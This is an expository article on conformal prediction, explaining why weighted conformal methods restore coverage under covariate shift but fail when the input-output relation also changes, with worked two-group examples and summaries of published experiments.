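# Why coverage guarantees survive a change in the inputs but fail when the input-output relation changes too

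## Prediction sets, calibration and the kinds of distribution shift

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. The user picks a rate, such as 90%, and the sets contain the true answer that often. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. Much of its appeal today is that the guarantee holds for any model, including large neural networks that nobody knows how to analyse directly.

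The guarantee holds when new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled cases that fixed the size of the sets. This often stops being true after deployment, for example, when a hospital starts to admit older patients or doctors adopt a drug that changes the course of an illness. Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift. When only the mix of inputs changes, weighted conformal prediction can restore the 90% coverage by reweighting the old labelled cases. When the relation between inputs and answers changes too, coverage can still miss 90% by any amount after reweighting, and the user cannot detect this from new cases without labels.

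### Split conformal prediction

Most people who use the method use a version with the name split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe. With the training of the model added at the start, it runs like this:

1. Train a model f on one part of the labelled data, then leave it alone.
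2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x badly. For numerical answers the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to class y will do.
3. Compute the score of every case in the calibration sample, which consists of n labelled cases that played no part in training.
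4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here 1−α is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, q.
5. For a new input x, return every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

With the absolute error as the score, the prediction set is the interval f(x) ± q. With the classifier score, it contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

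The calibration sample is separate from the training data because models overfit. Their errors tend to be smaller on the training data than on new data, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low.

The n+1 in step 4 matters in small samples. With ten calibration scores and a target of 90%, the formula gives rank ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, and the coverage is 10/11, about 91%. The ninth smallest score would be too low a threshold, even though nine of the ten calibration scores lie at or below it, because a new case scores at or below it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. With eight calibration cases, the formula gives rank 9, which does not exist. The convention is then to set q to infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible answer.

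### Why the coverage holds

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. A sequence of cases (Z₁, …, Zₘ) is exchangeable if reordering the cases never changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are cards drawn without replacement from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent. Temperature readings that climb year after year are not exchangeable, because later readings tend to be higher.

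Suppose the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, given the data that trained the model. The score function is already fixed, so the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Let S be the score of the new case with its true answer, which the user does not know yet, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

The set contains the true answer exactly when S ≤ q, that is, when S is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This is the same event as S being among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. (If S lies below the k-th smallest calibration score, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below S, so its rank is at most k. If S lies above it, at least k scores lie below S and its rank is at least k+1.) By exchangeability, S is equally likely to hold each of the n+1 ranks. Therefore

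coverage = k / (n+1).

Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, it is at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1. Dividing by n+1 gives

1−α ≤ coverage < 1−α + 1/(n+1).

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 90 and the coverage is exactly 90%. With 500 cases, the coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves both bounds in this way, and credits the lower bound to Vovk and colleagues and the upper bound to Lei and colleagues. The lower bound still holds when scores tie. Ties can push coverage above the upper bound, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that the excess is at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Breaking ties at random removes the excess.

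The argument holds whether the model is good or bad. A bad model makes large errors, which produce a large q and wide sets, and the wide sets cover the truth 90% of the time. But the argument requires that S be equally likely to hold each rank. If new cases come from a distribution on which the model makes larger errors, S will tend to rank near the top, and coverage will fall below the target.

### An average over cases

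The 90% is an average over everything random in the set-up, and it can hide a good deal.

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. A user has only one sample, and the resulting coverage will be somewhat above or below the target. For independent draws without ties, the long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of roughly √(α(1−α)/n). Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes, because with a 90% target, coverage then typically falls between 88% and 92%.

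The average over inputs is a bigger problem, because more data does not fix it. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the sets always contain the truth for people in the large group and never for people in the small one, coverage is 90%, as the theorem requires. The same can happen with classes. If 5% of scans show cancer, a procedure that returns the set {normal} for every scan has 95% coverage but misses every cancer.

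For classes, the remedy is to calibrate each one separately. The user computes one threshold from the calibration cases with cancer and another from the normal ones, and includes "cancer" in a new patient's set whenever the score for "cancer" is at or below the cancer threshold. The rank argument then applies within each class, so coverage is at least 1−α for cancers and for normal scans separately. At a 90% target, each class needs at least nine labelled calibration cases. With fewer, its threshold is infinite and the class appears in every set. The same approach works for inputs that fall into a small number of groups.

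No procedure can usefully guarantee coverage at every single input when inputs vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a procedure has 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, then for numerical answers it must return a set of infinite length at least 90% of the time. They take any input x and any answer y and alter the distribution slightly, so that a case is exactly (x, y) with a tiny probability ε. Under the altered distribution, y is the true answer at x, so the procedure must include y there at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n cases contains that case with probability at most nε, so for small enough ε the procedure almost always works from the same data as before. It must therefore include y under the original distribution as well. This holds for every y, so the set is too large to be useful.

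A change in the inputs is a problem only because of this impossibility. Sets with 90% coverage at every input would keep that coverage under any mix of inputs, but sets with 90% coverage only on average may lose it when the mix changes.

### Calibrated probabilities

Many models return a probability instead of a set. For these models, the property that corresponds to coverage is calibration, which means that the probabilities match frequencies. Among the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of having a disease, about 70% have it. Formally, if Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, a forecast f(X) is calibrated when P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p that it takes. (A calibration sample, by contrast, is the labelled data used to set the threshold q.) Calibration is also an average, taken over all the inputs that receive the same forecast. If 30% of a clinic's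 patients have the disease, a forecast of 30% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. Conformal prediction does not need calibrated probabilities. It can use a classifier's raw outputs as scores, and the coverage guarantee holds even when those outputs are badly overconfident.

### Four kinds of shift

Call the distribution that supplied the labelled data the source, P, and the distribution on which the model has to work the target, Q. Any joint distribution of an input X and an answer Y splits into two factors:

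P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X).

The first factor describes which inputs turn up and how often. The second describes how answers depend on inputs.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its calibration sample is half infants and half adults, but only 5% of the patients it is used on are infants. This is a covariate shift if identical scans carry the same chance of disease in both populations.

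A model might predict from a patient's chart at admission whether that patient will need intensive care. If the hospital then starts using a better drug, the charts look the same as before, but patients with a given chart need intensive care less often. This is a concept shift, because P(Y | X) has changed and P(X) has not.

A joint shift is a change in both the inputs and the input-output relation. For example, the hospital might adopt the better drug and begin admitting much older patients in the same winter. The term implies nothing about how the two changes are connected, and the hospital can't learn how well the drug works by counting its older patients.

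Label shift is defined by splitting the distribution the other way round, as P(Y) · P(X | Y). The frequencies of the answers, P(Y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X | Y), stays the same. In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) gives the example of a doctor who must tell colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms. In an epidemic, one of the diseases becomes more common, but each disease still produces the same symptoms as before.

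Label shift usually changes the relation between symptoms and diagnosis. Suppose every patient has either a cold or flu, and a high fever occurs in half of flu patients and a tenth of cold patients. When flu makes up 20% of cases, 10% of all patients have flu with a fever and 8% have a cold with a fever, so a feverish patient has flu with probability 10/18, or 56%. When flu rises to 50% of cases, those shares become 25% and 5%, and the probability rises to 25/30, or 83%. The share of feverish patients also rises, from 18% to 30%. Label shift is therefore a joint shift, because both P(X) and P(Y | X) change. The two changes have a known link, since the new disease frequencies determine both.

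### What other authors mean by these names

Research papers define "concept shift" in different ways, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses. Vovk uses the term for a change in X given Y, as when a new strain of flu brings different symptoms, and builds tests to detect that change. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) notes that other studies have used it for any change in distribution. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses it only for cases where P(X) or P(Y) stays fixed.

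*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls label shift "prior probability shift", following a 2012 attempt to standardise the vocabulary. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also lists the names "target shift" and "global drift", and states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Labelling a shift as one or the other therefore often requires an assumption about how the data were generated.

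"Joint shift" is the name most likely to mislead. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines a joint distribution shift as a covariate shift, a concept shift or both. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) also applies the term to any case where the joint distributions of source and target differ. A pure covariate shift therefore counts as a joint shift, so a method can do well on "joint shift" without having handled much change in the relation between inputs and answers.

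### An example with two groups

In this example, a model predicts a number, and the score is the absolute error. The inputs fall into two groups. Group A makes up 80% of the source distribution and has absolute errors uniform between 0 and 1. Group B makes up the other 20% and has absolute errors uniform between 0 and 2. The calibration sample is large enough that chance fluctuations in the threshold are negligible.

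For any threshold t between 0 and 1, a share t of the errors in group A and a share t/2 of the errors in group B lie at or below it. Over the whole source that comes to

0.8 × t + 0.2 × t/2 = 0.9t,

which reaches 90% at t = 1. So q = 1, and the prediction set is the model's prediction plus or minus 1. In group A that covers every case. In group B it covers half of them. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as it should be.

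In this example, a user could calibrate the groups separately, with thresholds of 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B, and get 90% coverage in each. But scans and documents don't come already divided into two groups, and a single threshold normally gives somewhat uneven coverage across different kinds of input.

Coverage on the target, with the threshold still at 1, is

Q(A) × c(A) + Q(B) × c(B),

where Q(A) and Q(B) are the shares of the two groups in the target, and c(A) and c(B) are the probabilities that an error in each group is at most 1. A covariate shift between the groups alters the shares and leaves c(A) = 1 and c(B) = 0.5 as they were. A concept shift keeps the shares and can alter c(A) and c(B). Under a joint shift all four numbers can move. Unlabelled cases from the target are enough to estimate the shares, since that only takes counting. Without some further assumption, they carry no information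 about c(A) and c(B), because an error is the distance between a prediction and a true answer, and the true answers are missing.

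## Why coverage can be restored when only the inputs change

Suppose the target reverses the mix of the two groups, so that A makes up 20% of cases and B makes up 80%. The errors within each group are the same as before. With the threshold still at 1, coverage is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The user asked for 90% and gets 60%.

The old labelled cases are still good evidence about the errors in each group. There are just too many from A and too few from B. The user can correct for this by counting every case from A as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a case and every case from B as 0.8/0.2 = 4 cases. For a threshold t between 1 and 2, the reweighted share of errors at or below t is

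0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × t/2 = 0.2 + 0.4t,

which reaches 90% at t = 1.75. Intervals of ±1.75 cover every case in A and 87.5% of those in B, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9. The only new information the user needed was the size of each group in the target, and unlabelled cases supply that.

The numbers 0.25 and 4 are values of the density ratio w(x), which measures how likely an input x is under the target relative to the source.

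### When to expect a fixed relation

Reweighting is best justified when people chose which examples to label by looking only at the inputs. Suppose a laboratory tests the molecules that are cheapest to make, and the cost depends only on a molecule's structure. The tested molecules may look very different from the untested ones. But a given structure has the same chance of being active whether or not the laboratory has tested it, so P(Y | X) is the same in both groups by construction.

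Sometimes there are scientific reasons to expect the input-output relation to stay fixed. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, argue that physical laws determine a molecule's properties, which should therefore not change between datasets if the experimental conditions are comparable. This argument is harder to make about patients, because doctors change treatments and record-keeping. More detailed inputs usually help, since a cause that is part of X can change in frequency without changing P(Y | X), but they also make the density ratio harder to estimate.

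If the relation stays fixed, the user needs no target labels. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants prediction intervals for an outcome that is expensive to measure. Another hospital has already measured this outcome on its own patients. The first hospital only has to describe its patient population, and the second can then construct the intervals.

### The weighted threshold

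Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, changes only the way the user finds the threshold. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The new case gets the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum. Its score is unknown, so the method places this weight at infinity. The threshold is the smallest calibration score t such that the cases scoring at or below t have a total weight of at least 1−α. If the total weight of all n calibration cases is less than 1−α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every answer. When all the ratios are equal, each weight is 1/(n+1) and the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

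The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues makes these assumptions:

- The calibration cases are independent draws from the source P.
- The new case is an independent draw from the target Q.
- P(Y | X) is the same in both.
- The target puts no probability on inputs that have probability zero under the source.

The set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1−α, for any model, score and sample size. The user only needs to know w up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels in the weights.

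The threshold now depends on the new input, which matters in small samples. With eight calibration cases from A and two from B, the ratios add up to 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 = 10. A new case from B adds 4, so the calibration cases hold only 10/14 of the weight, or 71%. This is below the 90% target, so the set for the new case contains every answer. For a finite set, the calibration ratios must add up to at least 36, which takes about 36 cases, compared with nine without weights.

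### Why the weights give the right coverage

If the n calibration cases are shuffled together with the new case and its true answer, then without a shift each of the n+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. The proof for ordinary conformal prediction relies on this. With a shift, a case that is more typical of the target is more likely to be the new one, and the proof for shifted inputs includes a calculation of how much more likely.

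Write z₁, …, zₙ₊₁ for the cases in the pile, and P(z) and Q(z) for the densities of a case z = (x, y) under source and target. The draws are independent, so the density of the arrangement in which zᵢ is the new case is Q(zᵢ) times the product of P(zⱼ) over all the other cases. With r(z) = Q(z)/P(z), this equals

r(zᵢ) × P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ₊₁).

The product of the P terms is the same whichever case is the new one, so it cancels:

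probability that zᵢ is the new case = r(zᵢ) / (r(z₁) + … + r(zₙ₊₁)).

Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. Their definition, which is a little more general, requires the joint density to be a product of one weight function for each case and a function that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. If all the weight functions equal 1, this is ordinary exchangeability.

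Let t be the smallest score for which the cases in the pile scoring at or below t have at least 1−α of the total weight. Given the pile, the probability that the new case scores at or below t equals those cases' share of the total weight, which is at least 1−α. This bound holds for every pile, so it also holds on average over piles.

The user can't compute this t, because it depends on the new case's score, S. The user can instead compute a threshold with the new case's weight moved from S to infinity, which doesn't change whether the true answer is in the set. If S is above t, the move leaves the threshold at t, so the true answer stays outside the set. If S is at or below t, the move can't lower the threshold, so the true answer stays inside.

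Nothing so far depends on the kind of shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues in fact prove the result for the ratio r of whole cases, inputs and answers together. That ratio splits into two factors:

r(x, y) = w(x) × Q(y | x) / P(y | x).

Under a covariate shift, the second factor is 1 for every x and y, so r(x, y) = w(x). The proof uses the assumption that P(Y | X) is unchanged only in this step, but the method depends on it completely. The user can learn w from inputs alone, whereas the second factor involves the target's Y values. If that factor is not 1, the weights are wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

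The theorem gives no upper bound on coverage, unlike the one for ordinary conformal prediction. Without weights, raising the threshold past one more calibration score adds 1/(n+1) to the total, but a heavily weighted score can add much more, so the total may jump well past 1−α. Tibshirani and colleagues say a useful upper bound would need conditions on the weights.

### The airfoil experiment

Users rarely know w, but they can estimate it with any classifier that outputs probabilities. They label the calibration inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, then train the classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x belongs to the target sample are w(x) times the ratio of the two sample sizes. That ratio is constant, so the odds can serve as the weights.

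Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method, with a target coverage of 90%, on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five inputs such as sound frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they randomly split the data, using a quarter to fit a linear regression, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. They then created a shifted test set by drawing from the test half with probabilities proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ describes the layer of slow air along the wing.

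| Test set and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Shift, no weights | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shift, weights estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Weighting also did little harm on the unshifted test set. Logistic regression weights gave nearly the same coverage and interval lengths as no weights, and random forest weights made both slightly more variable.

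In *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with a method that returns a whole probability distribution for the answer. Over 1,000 trials, coverage of their 80% intervals fell below 80% after the shift, and using the true weights restored it to 80%. They conjecture that their distributions are valid in general but don't prove it.

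These experiments are good evidence that the method does what the theorem guarantees, but weak evidence about real shifts. The shifted cases came from the same dataset, so the relation between inputs and noise could not change. There were only five inputs, and the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of them, as logistic regression assumes.

### Shifts that raise coverage

An input shift can also push coverage above the target. If the mix in the two-group example moves to 95% A and 5% B, coverage at the old threshold of 1 is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%. Reweighting then lowers the threshold to about 0.92, which narrows the intervals.

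There is a simple formula for the change. Let c(x) be the coverage at input x with the old threshold. Average coverage is E[c(X)] on the source and E[w(X)c(X)] on the target, with both averages taken over source inputs. Since w averages to 1 over the source,

change in coverage = covariance of w(X) and c(X).

Coverage falls when the target puts more weight on inputs where coverage was low, and rises in the opposite case. If c(x) is the same everywhere, no input shift can change overall coverage. In the shift to 80% B, the covariance is 0.8 × (0.25 − 1) × 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.3, which equals the change in coverage from 90% to 60%.

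### Inputs that the source lacks

Reweighting can't guarantee coverage for inputs that never occur in the source. Suppose 5% of target cases come from a third group, C, and the source contains none. The user can still get 90% coverage on the other 95% of cases. But coverage in C could be between 0 and 100%, so overall coverage could be between 85.5% and 90.5%. The safe choice is to return every possible answer for inputs from C, or to hand those cases to a person.

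Inputs that are merely rare in the source cause a milder version of the same problem, because a few calibration cases then carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over the calibration cases. In the shift to 80% B, the average of w is 1 and the average of w² is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so the effective sample size is n/3.25, or about 31% of n. If B made up only 1% of the source instead of 20%, its weight would be 80, and the effective sample size would be under 2% of n.

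Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule on the airfoil data. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without. They then ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with the calibration sample cut to the effective size, and coverage varied almost exactly as much as it had with weights.

### Errors in the estimated ratio

If the user's estimate ŵ is wrong, the method aims at the wrong target. It gives the right coverage for a distribution Q̂ whose density ratio is ŵ, not for the true target Q. The probability of any event, including a miss, differs between Q and Q̂ by at most their total variation distance. Once ŵ is scaled to average 1 over the source, this distance is

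½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

So an error in the ratio can lower coverage by up to half the error's mean absolute size. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, credits this bound to Lei and Candès.

The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose the user estimates the target as 70% B when it is really 80%. The estimated weights are 0.375 and 3.5, and the bound allows a loss of ½ × (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. But the threshold is 1.71 instead of 1.75, and coverage is 88.6%.

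Pournaderi proves a tighter bound that helps explain the difference. An error in the weights matters only if it is related to the score. If the estimated ratio is too high for left-handed patients and too low for right-handed ones, but the model's errors follow the same distribution in both groups, the mistake has no effect on coverage. In the example with 70% B, the tighter bound is five points instead of ten. But users can't calculate either bound, because both involve the true ratio.

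Doubly robust methods offer some protection against a poor estimate. They combine the estimated ratio with a second model, m(x), that estimates the probability that a case with input x scores at or below t. The usual estimate of coverage on the target is

average of m(x) over target inputs + weighted average of (hit − m(x)) over labelled source cases,

where a hit is 1 if the case scores at or below t and 0 otherwise. If m is right, the second term averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second term corrects the errors in m. So the user needs only one of the two to be accurate. Pournaderi cites two such methods, one by Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen and one by Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen. Their guarantees hold in the limit of large samples, while the theorem for known weights holds at any size. They also need a fixed relation, since the correction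 uses source answers to fix predictions about the target.

### High-dimensional inputs

A ratio over five inputs is much easier to estimate than one over images or molecules. But even with many inputs, the user can sometimes estimate a simpler ratio instead. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a study that predicts life expectancy from a large set of genetic measurements, in which the target population differs only in its mix of ancestries. If people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genes in both populations, and ancestry affects life expectancy only through the genes, then the ratio depends on ancestry alone, and the user can estimate it by counting the people of each ancestry in both populations.

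Laghuvarapu and colleagues studied a case with no such shortcut. They trained neural networks to predict five properties of molecules, such as toxicity, and tested them on the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset. They estimated weights from the 64 numbers each network used to summarise a molecule. They then measured how far coverage was from each target, from 50% to 90% in steps of five points, and averaged the differences. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

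| Dataset | No weights | Density estimates | Classifier | Kernel matching | Kernel matching, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, weights from a classifier or from density estimates performed worse than no weights. A classifier that separates two samples almost perfectly gives some inputs very large odds, so a handful of cases determine the threshold.

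Kernel mean matching, the method that Laghuvarapu and colleagues recommend, doesn't estimate the ratio. It searches directly for weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the target inputs, as measured by the averages of a large family of smooth functions. The weights must average about 1, and none may exceed a cap, which was 30 in these experiments. Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that the coverage error is at most the sum of a multiple of the remaining mismatch, a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the effective sample size, and an approximation error. A lower cap helps keep the effective sample size large but can leave a larger mismatch.

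The last column looks best, but it describes an easier task. That version selects the half of the test molecules that most resemble the calibration sample and gives no guarantee for the rest. This may suit a chemist who can set the unfamiliar molecules aside.

On the blood-brain barrier data (BBB-Martins), a gap of 32 points remained even with kernel matching. One likely reason is poor overlap, since the test set was designed to contain the most unusual molecules. Another possible reason is that physics determines a molecule's properties from its full structure, not from a summary of 64 numbers. Two molecules with the same summary can have different properties, so the relation between summary and properties can change even when the relation between molecule and properties doesn't.

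### Guarantees for one calibration sample

Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over calibration samples. For large samples, Pournaderi gives the exact variance of coverage from one calibration sample to the next. In the shift to 80% B with 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the unweighted method without a shift. The 1.9 figure is higher than the 1.7 that the effective sample size would suggest, because every miss comes from group B, where each calibration case has a weight of four.

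Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, found the same loss of reliability on four public datasets, where weighting made very low and very high coverage more common. They also proved a bound on how far coverage is likely to fall below the target in a single sample. But the bound contains a constant of unknown size, so nobody can use it to certify a particular threshold. It also depends on the largest density ratio, even if very few cases have a ratio that large.

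Pournaderi removes both problems with a short argument. If coverage falls more than γ short of its target, the threshold must lie below a fixed score, the one that exactly 1−α−γ of target cases fall below. That can happen only if the calibration cases below this fixed score carry too much weight. The excess is a sum of independent, bounded terms, and standard inequalities limit how often such a sum is far from its mean.

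To use the result, the user sets a target a little higher than the coverage they want. For the shift to 80% B with 1,000 calibration cases, Pournaderi's formula gives a target of 94.9%. Coverage will then be at least 90% for at least 95% of calibration samples. The drawback is that the threshold rises from 1.75 to about 1.87.

The required margin depends on the average of w² and on the average ratio among the α share of target cases where the ratio is largest. The maximum ratio has only a minor effect, which helps when a shift is extreme but affects few cases. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the source to about 1% of the target. Its members have a ratio of 21, but at a 5% error rate the variance that sets the margin is only about a quarter of what a bound based on the maximum would give. An earlier method by Park and colleagues, which keeps each calibration case with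 a probability proportional to its ratio, would keep about 5% of the sample in this example.

Pournaderi proves that for any method with a single threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage miss its target by an amount proportional to √(E[w²]α(1−α)/n), with probability at least one quarter. The shift itself therefore causes some loss of precision that a better choice of threshold can't remove.

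### Coverage under many input shifts at once

A user may face several target distributions, or may have to choose the prediction sets before seeing any target inputs. No procedure can usefully guarantee coverage at every input, but the method in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) maintains coverage under every input shift in a family the user chooses.

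Their method replaces the single threshold with a function g(x), a weighted sum of d functions that the user picks, such as indicators of age groups. It fits g to the calibration scores by quantile regression, with a penalty of 1−α for each unit by which a score exceeds g(x) and α for each unit by which it falls short. To decide whether an answer y belongs in the set for a new input x, the method adds the pair (x, y) to the data as if y were the true answer, refits g, and keeps y if its score is at most g(x).

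Now let f be any function in the family that is never negative, and consider the target whose density is proportional to f(x) times the source density. Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage on this target is at least 1−α. At the best fit, nudging g in the direction of f can't lower the total charge, so the derivative in that direction is zero. If no score lies exactly on the fitted curve, this means that

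Σ f(Xᵢ) × (hitᵢ − (1−α)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all n+1 cases and hitᵢ is 1 if case i scores at or below g(Xᵢ) and 0 otherwise. The fit treats the new case like all the others. When the new case comes from the source, every term therefore has the same expected value, which must be zero. For the new case, that is the same as saying that coverage weighted by f equals 1−α. The full proof deals with scores on the curve, which can only push coverage up.

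In the two-group example, the family of functions that are constant within each group gives almost the same thresholds as calibrating each group separately, which are 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B. Coverage is therefore about 90% under any mix of the two groups. When B makes up 80% of cases, the average threshold is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.62, so the intervals are narrower on average than with the single reweighted threshold of 1.75.

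The groups may overlap, as smokers and people over 65 do. For continuous scores, coverage in a group exceeds 1−α by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n+1 and the group's share of the source. With five groups, 1,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up 20% of the source, this limit is about 2.5 percentage points.

A larger family gives broader protection but needs more data. Once d reaches n+1, the curve can pass through every score, and the set contains every answer. For infinite families, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty on complicated curves. Coverage then differs from the target by an amount that depends on the shift, but the method can estimate this amount from the data. In a simulation with two narrow, bell-shaped input shifts, the estimates matched the observed coverage.

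## Why the same correction fails when the input-output relation also changes

Take the target from before, with 20% of inputs in group A and 80% in group B. Now suppose that group B's errors are uniform between 0 and 4 instead of between 0 and 2. The inputs look exactly as they did, so the user computes the same weights, 0.25 and 4, and the same threshold, 1.75. Intervals of ±1.75 still cover every case in A, but in B they cover only 1.75/4 of cases, or 43.75%. Coverage is

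0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.55.

For 90% coverage, the threshold t must satisfy 0.2 + 0.8 × t/4 = 0.9, which gives t = 3.5. The largest error in the source is 2, so reweighting the source scores cannot produce a finite threshold that high.

Other changes in group B have other effects, although the user returns intervals of ±1.75 in every case:

| Group B's errors in the target | Coverage at 1.75 | Threshold that gives 90% |
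|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.9 |
| 0 to 2 (relation unchanged) | 90% | 1.75 |
| 0 to 4 | 55% | 3.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 34% | 8.75 |

If every error in B exceeded 1.75, coverage would be 20%. If the same happened in A, it would be zero.

The other label-free methods do no better. A doubly robust estimate of coverage at a threshold of 1.75 is 90% in every row of the table, because both of its parts are fitted to source answers. The method of Gibbs and colleagues sets thresholds of about 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B, which maintain coverage under any change in the mix of the two groups. But when B's errors range from 0 to 4, these thresholds cover only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 54% of cases.

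### The missing factor in the weights

The user's weights include only the first factor of the whole-case ratio, r(x, y) = w(x) × Q(y | x) / P(y | x). In the first row of the table, B's errors shrink to between 0 and 1, so errors up to 1 become twice as common in B as they were in the source, and larger ones disappear. The second factor is therefore 2 for errors up to 1 and 0 for larger ones, which makes the correct weight for a case from B either 4 × 2 = 8 or 0. With these weights, the share of errors at or below t is 0.2t + 0.8t = t, which gives the correct threshold of 0.9.

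But a user must know how large the errors in the target are to find the numbers 8 and 0, and Ai and Ren (2025) note in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that target inputs don't identify this part of the shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore consider the general theorem useful only where the user can estimate r. The main examples are covariate shift, where r depends only on x, and label shift, where r depends only on y.

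The correction fails because the user doesn't know enough about the target distribution, not because of a limit of conformal prediction itself. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that a valid version of conformal prediction exists whenever the calibration cases and the new case have a joint density, even if the cases depend on one another. If all the cases are shuffled together, this version weights each one by the probability that it is the new case. To compute these weights, the user has to know the joint density and, in general, sum over all (n+1)! orderings of the n calibration cases and the new one.

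Adding the cause of the change to the inputs doesn't restore the guarantee if that cause is absent from the source data. The hospital with the better drug could record who received it, and the relation between chart, treatment and outcome might then be the same before and after. But no patient in the source received the drug, so inputs that include it have probability zero there, and reweighting can't guarantee coverage for them.

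*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a related difficulty with language models. A model answers the same questions at calibration and at test time, but some test questions come with a transcript of peers that puts pressure on the model. Since the questions are identical, w(x) = 1 for all of them and weighting changes nothing. Coverage was the same with and without weights, even when the weights came from an oracle that knew in advance which questions would come under pressure. The correct answers stay the same, but the model's output for a given question changes, and this changes the score enough to break the guarantee. Treating the transcript as part of the input would turn this into a covariate shift, but there is no fixed distribution of attacks from which to compute a density ratio.

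### A formula for the lost coverage

Write F_P(t | x) for the probability that a source case with input x scores at or below t, and F_Q(t | x) for the same probability in the target. The weighted threshold t depends on the calibration sample and on the new input, but not on the new answer. For a new input x, the set therefore contains the true answer with probability F_Q(t | x). Had the relation stayed fixed, this probability would have been F_P(t | x), which the theorem for weighted conformal prediction guarantees to be at least 1−α on average over target inputs. The coverage lost to the change in the relation is the difference between the two:

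coverage lost = average over target inputs of [F_P(t | x) − F_Q(t | x)].

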